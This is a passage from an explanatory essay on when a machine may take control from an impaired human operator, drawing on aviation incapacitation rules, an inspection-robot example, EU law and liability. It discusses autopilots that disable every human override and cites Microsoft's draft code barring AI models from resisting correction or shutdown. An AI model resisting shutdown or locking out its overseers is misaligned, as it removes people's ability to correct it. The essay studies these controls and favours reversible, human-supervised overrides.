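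Garmin's statement supports the account of the landing, but the claim that the pilots were fit throughout comes from their employer. The employer knows what the pilots reported, but it also has an interest in their reputation. If the claim is correct, the system misclassified two fit pilots, and the mistake did no harm because they could have taken back control at any time. In that case, a pilot who does not cancel an override is not necessarily incapacitated and may simply agree with it.

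### The uninterruptible autopilot

Boeing has patented a system that would take away this choice. *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle*, granted in 2006, describes an autopilot for use when someone threatens the security of the cockpit, as in a hijacking. It could engage automatically, or someone on board or on the ground could engage it. It would then disable every onboard means of overriding it or switching it off, and would draw power from a supply that nobody on the aircraft could reach. The patent does not show that Boeing built the system or that any airline uses it.

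The case for letting a machine override a fit pilot is that a hijacker who can fly, or who can force a pilot to obey, can use any override that the pilot can use. The threat may also come from a pilot. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He could still handle the aircraft, so a system designed to detect poor flying would not have been triggered. Auto-GCAS might not have helped either, because anyone who is conscious can override it.

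False alarms are a serious objection to automatic engagement because attacks on cockpits are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that hijackers attack one flight in 10 million, and that the system detects every attack but also engages by mistake on one flight in a million. There would be ten mistakes for every real attack, so only about 9% of engagements would be correct. Requiring a person to engage the system might reduce mistakes, but everyone's safety would then depend on that person's judgement. Control from the ground would also give attackers a reason to break into the radio link, which they could do without boarding the aircraft.

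Even if the autopilot engaged when it should, the pilots could not disconnect it if a sensor later failed or its wiring caught fire. The first Lion Air crew survived because they could cut the power to a motor driven by false data. Under the patent's design, a similar fault in the autopilot would continue until someone on the ground noticed and corrected it, which would require a working link.

A system could resist hijackers without locking everyone out for the rest of the flight, for example by blocking only a course that led into terrain or a building. This would be a hard limit with a danger trigger, and it would not have to distinguish a pilot from a hijacker. It could still respond to a false danger, as Qantas Flight 72's computers did, but the pilots would regain control as soon as that danger disappeared from the data.

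## Who can overrule the machine, and who answers for a wrong override?

Airlines train each pilot to watch for signs that the other is incapacitated and to take over if necessary. Aviation therefore has decades of experience with people making the decision that a takeover rule would give to a machine.

### The two-communication rule

By the late 1980s, most airline crews followed a rule from United Airlines (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 1988). A pilot should suspect subtle incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond appropriately when spoken to. A single failure is enough if the aircraft has also strayed significantly from its standard procedure or flight path. If safety is about to suffer, the pilot who is not flying takes command. For example, that pilot might call out twice that the aircraft is too low, get no reply, take the controls and announce "I've got it".

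The rule combines a state trigger with a danger trigger, so a pilot needs less evidence that a colleague is incapacitated when the aircraft is already off course. It also tests more than a railway vigilance device does, because it requires an appropriate response, and answering "fine" to a warning about altitude is not one.

The rule works less well when the impaired pilot argues. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, note that such a pilot may deny the problem or be unaware of it, and that the other pilot may find it hard to take over. They also cite a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation in which detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and averaged 90 seconds.

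Once the second pilot acts, the takeover nearly always works. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* describes 800 simulated incapacitations at critical moments of flight, with no other major failures, of which only about 1 in 400 ended in a simulated crash.

### What a second pilot adds

Medical standards for airline pilots depend on this backup. Under the "1 percent rule", a pilot may have up to a 1% chance of incapacitation per year, or roughly one in a million per hour. ALPA's *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025), from a pilots' union, explains that the rule assumes a second pilot cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000. The resulting accident rate per hour is

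0.01 / (8,760 × 1,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in a billion, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor of 1,000 comes from assuming that a tenth of flying time is critical and that one incapacitation in 100 during that time causes a crash.

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety cannot currently be demonstrated. They could not rule out that better technology would change this conclusion, because manufacturers had not given them details of some planned systems.

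One problem is detecting incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice illogical inputs, closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and ask about it. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Some Boeing aircraft display an alert when the pilots have not touched certain controls for a set time, but a fit pilot may also have little to do for long periods of a cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed just after a check would go unnoticed for almost that long.

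The sleeping pilot may also be slow to take over. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and in an emergency they may take part in decisions before the grogginess has passed. The pilot left flying may be tired too. In one of the project's simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

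A second pilot also corrects mistakes by an unimpaired colleague, which an impairment detector would not catch. In another simulator experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error was discovered only when the other pilot returned.

According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot operations. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists monitoring of pilots' health and workload among the systems EASA expects. Rutten and colleagues add that something must stop an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls. This lockout would last only until another human was flying the aircraft.

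### A second person for a robot

An inspection robot's operator may also have a colleague nearby or a remote supervisor who could confirm or reject an override. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 67 of 1,000 robot runs, but only 18 of those runs involved an impaired operator. Suppose a supervisor confirms 95% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the false ones. The robot would then override about 17 impaired operators and 5 fit ones, so 78% of overrides would be correct instead of 27%.

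This assumes that the supervisor forms an independent judgement. A supervisor who sees only the robot's camera feed and a message reading "operator impaired" has little reason to disagree. If the supervisor rejected only 30% of the false flags, 34 fit operators would lose control, and only a third of overrides would be correct. Supervisors who watch several robots may know even less about each one. Reinmund and colleagues cite the "automation conundrum", in which people overseeing more reliable automation are less likely to be ready to take over from it. A supervisor should therefore speak to the operator before seeing the robot's assessment. In the damaged building, the operator could explain in a short conversation that someone is trapped behind the wall.

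A robot sliding towards a stairwell has no time to wait for confirmation. One solution is to let the robot act alone for the few seconds needed to avoid an accident or stop safely, but require the supervisor's agreement before it can refuse the operator's next request for control.

The robot also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the supervisor. If the operator's own link fails, the robot may have to drive itself for a while, as Reinmund and colleagues point out for disaster response. But a lost signal is not evidence of impairment, and a robot that treated it as such could lock out a fit operator because a thick wall blocked the radio. If only the supervisor's link fails, the robot could test the operator and return control with speed limited to walking pace, so that a radio fault does not make a temporary override permanent.

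### Three rules on human intervention

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk where it does not ban it, so a takeover rule based on anger would fall under Article 14 even if it qualified for the safety exception to the workplace ban. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. EU legislators have been revising when and how the high-risk rules apply to machinery.

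Article 14 protects the people assigned to oversee the system, who may or may not include the operator. An employer could assign oversight to a supervisor and let the robot lock the operator out, as long as the supervisor could end the lockout. If the operator were the only overseer, a lockout would disable the person Article 14 is meant to empower. For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require such confirmation when a machine removes someone from the controls.

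The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more with stopping machines than with steering them. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. Remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive. A mobile machine that drives itself must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position, but only while that person can see, directly or indirectly, the area where it is moving. That condition partly addresses the supervisor's limited view. None of these provisions gives a particular operator a right to steer.

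Microsoft's draft code of conduct covers the company's own AI models, not robots or cars, but it takes a stricter position on human control. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure even if they complete the task. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the draft's main objective, that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI". *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned to revise it by the end of the year.

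| Rule | Who can intervene | What they can do | Room for a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | People assigned to oversight | Reverse outputs or stop the system | Yes, if an overseer can end it |
| Machinery Regulation | Anyone at an emergency stop, or the supervisor of a self-driving machine | Stop the machine; the supervisor can also move it to safety | For steering, but not for stopping |
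| Microsoft's draft | "Humans" | Correct the model or shut it down | None for shutdown; unclear for other commands |

Under Microsoft's principle, the operator would always be able to switch the inspection robot off. The robot might still be allowed to refuse the operator's steering, depending on whether grabbing the joystick counts as a correction and whether the robot must still accept corrections from an impaired operator. Reuters reports that Microsoft asked the public a related question about how its AI should interact with someone in a sensitive state.

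As in Carey's reply to the off-switch game, a mistaken order to stop usually does little harm. But when someone needs rescue, stopping is much less useful than steering.

### Can a lockout be under meaningful human control?

Philosophers and engineers use "meaningful human control" for the idea that people can control a machine, and be responsible for it, without operating it at every moment. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the term to debates about autonomous weapons and sets out two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018:

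- **Tracking:** the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and changes when those reasons change.
- **Tracing:** at least one person is able to exert control over the machine and bears moral responsibility for what it does.

A lockout rule agreed in advance could meet both conditions. Designers, employers and regulators can exercise control, as well as the operator. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for if-then rules that set what a human must do based on a weapon's mission, location and method. A takeover rule could work the same way: if the operator fails two prompts while the robot is moving, the robot stops and calls the supervisor. The rule would track the operator's own interest in safety, and the people who approved it could answer for it. An operator who agreed to the rule while rested would have shared in that control.

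The main objection on tracking is that a rule written last month can't respond to a radio message that arrived a minute ago. Calvert distinguishes distal reasons, such as society's interest in safety, from proximal ones, such as a driver's reason for turning now. A lockout puts the distal reason first just when the proximal one may be new and important. Tracing can also fail, because the engineer who chose the threshold doesn't know about the trapped colleague, and the operator who does know can't act. If the employer then blames the operator for being formally in charge, it holds someone responsible who had no control.

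Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, study an arrangement in which robots pass morally sensitive decisions to humans and make the others themselves. Choosing between a trapped person and the robot's safety would be such a decision. If the operator is impaired, the decision should go to another human, so a lockout without a reachable supervisor would not meet this requirement. The five experts they consulted thought researchers could measure parts of the tracing condition for meaningful human control through people's situation awareness and performance. By that standard, a supervisor who approves overrides without understanding the scene would not provide meaningful control, even if they are formally responsible.

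A lockout can therefore satisfy both conditions if it is brief and lets new reasons reach someone who can end it. A rule that shuts out every human until the mission ends satisfies tracking only if its designers foresaw every relevant reason, which is unlikely in a collapsed building.

### Liability for acting and for failing to act

If the robot wrongly keeps control and drives away from the trapped colleague, and the delay makes that person's injuries worse, the colleague could sue the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

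Even a detector that works as designed will flag some fit operators, so one wrong override does not prove a defect. A court would have to decide whether the robot is as safe as people are entitled to expect, given the detector's error rate and the available ways to correct an error. A robot that lets a supervisor reverse its mistakes would be easier to defend than an equally accurate one that does not.

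The employer may also be liable if it lowered the threshold, skipped training or ignored complaints about false alarms. A supervisor who confirmed the override without looking may be liable too. The operator is the hardest to blame because they tried to do the right thing.

Suppose the robot returns control to an exhausted operator, who drives it into a rescue worker. The employer may be at fault for keeping the operator on shift. The manufacturer's liability depends partly on what the robot was supposed to do. If the manufacturer advertised protection against exhausted operators, the robot's failure to provide it could be a defect. If the robot never had a detector, the claimant would have to argue that a safe robot needs one. Installing a detector can also create evidence against the manufacturer, because the log may record that the robot estimated a 60% chance of impairment and returned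 control anyway. Unless the law requires detectors, this could discourage manufacturers from fitting them.

Liability can also change the threshold for an override. Let k₁ be the share of the damage that the manufacturer pays for when the robot is driving, and k₀ the share it pays for when the operator is driving. A manufacturer that minimises its own costs will have the robot keep control when

k₁ × M < k₀ × [p × H1 + (1 − p) × H0].

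If the manufacturer pays the same share of the damage whether the robot or the operator causes it, the threshold for the better robot (M = 2, H0 = 1, H1 = 20) is 5%, as before. If the manufacturer pays for all the damage the robot does but only a quarter of the damage the operator does, the threshold rises to 37%. If those shares were reversed, the robot would override every operator.

These costs mostly leave out W, the wrong of overriding a competent person. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not being prevented from making a decision. An operator locked out for two minutes without further harm would have no claim under it, so regulators or employers would have to protect the operator's interest in deciding in other ways.

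### What the machine must record

To judge an override afterwards, investigators need to know what the machine measured, what it concluded and what the people involved did.

| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, including gaps and faults | Whether the machine had good evidence |
| Inferred state, its probability, the threshold and the software version | Whether the machine followed its rule |
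| Operator's commands, replies to prompts and stated reasons | Whether the operator was responsive and knew something the machine did not |
| Reason the machine gave at the time | Whether it told the operator the real cause |
| Machine's estimate of its own driving, and its route | Whether keeping control was likely to help |
| Supervisor's display, decision and response time | Whether confirmation was a real check |

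Even a complete log shows only that the detector classified someone as impaired. Deciding whether it was right requires independent evidence, such as a breath test or reaction test soon afterwards, because otherwise the detector's output could be the only evidence of its own accuracy.

A robot that saves data only when it takes control leaves no record of the times it failed to override an impaired operator, but saving everything would put each operator under permanent surveillance. As a compromise, the robot could overwrite the data every few minutes and keep it only after an override, a refused request or a collision.

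The Machinery Regulation requires some self-learning machines to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that manufacturers can show authorities that the machine complies. An injured person might get the records through the Product Liability Directive, which lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

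### Contesting the decision and limiting the data

To let an operator contest an override on the spot, the robot should name the trigger in terms the operator can answer, such as "You missed two prompts" rather than "safety mode active." It should also offer a test the operator can pass and a direct line to someone with authority to return control.

After the mission, the operator should be able to see the record, add an explanation and have a person review the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. That right would probably apply to automatically dismissing someone because of repeated lockouts, but probably not to a lockout of a few seconds.

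Employers may want to use the data in decisions about staff. Heart rate and eye closure could reveal an illness or pregnancy, and a workload score might seem a convenient way to choose whom to promote. Consent is weak protection when staff could lose their jobs for refusing. Rutten and colleagues argue in a 2024 report that the GDPR, medical confidentiality laws and pilots' own refusal may rule out using medical devices to monitor pilots' vital signs. This is a strict reading, since the GDPR allows some use of health data in occupational medicine, but such monitoring may still be hard to introduce.

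Misuse could also make the detector less accurate. The same report estimates that medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Robot operators who expected a bad reading to damage their careers would have a similar reason to cover a camera or take a drug that slows the heart. Keeping the raw data away from managers would reduce that incentive.

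Operators should still have access to their own results. If the robot takes control from one operator far more often than from colleagues, and that operator keeps passing the tests afterwards, the detector is probably misjudging them, and the record may be their only way to prove it.
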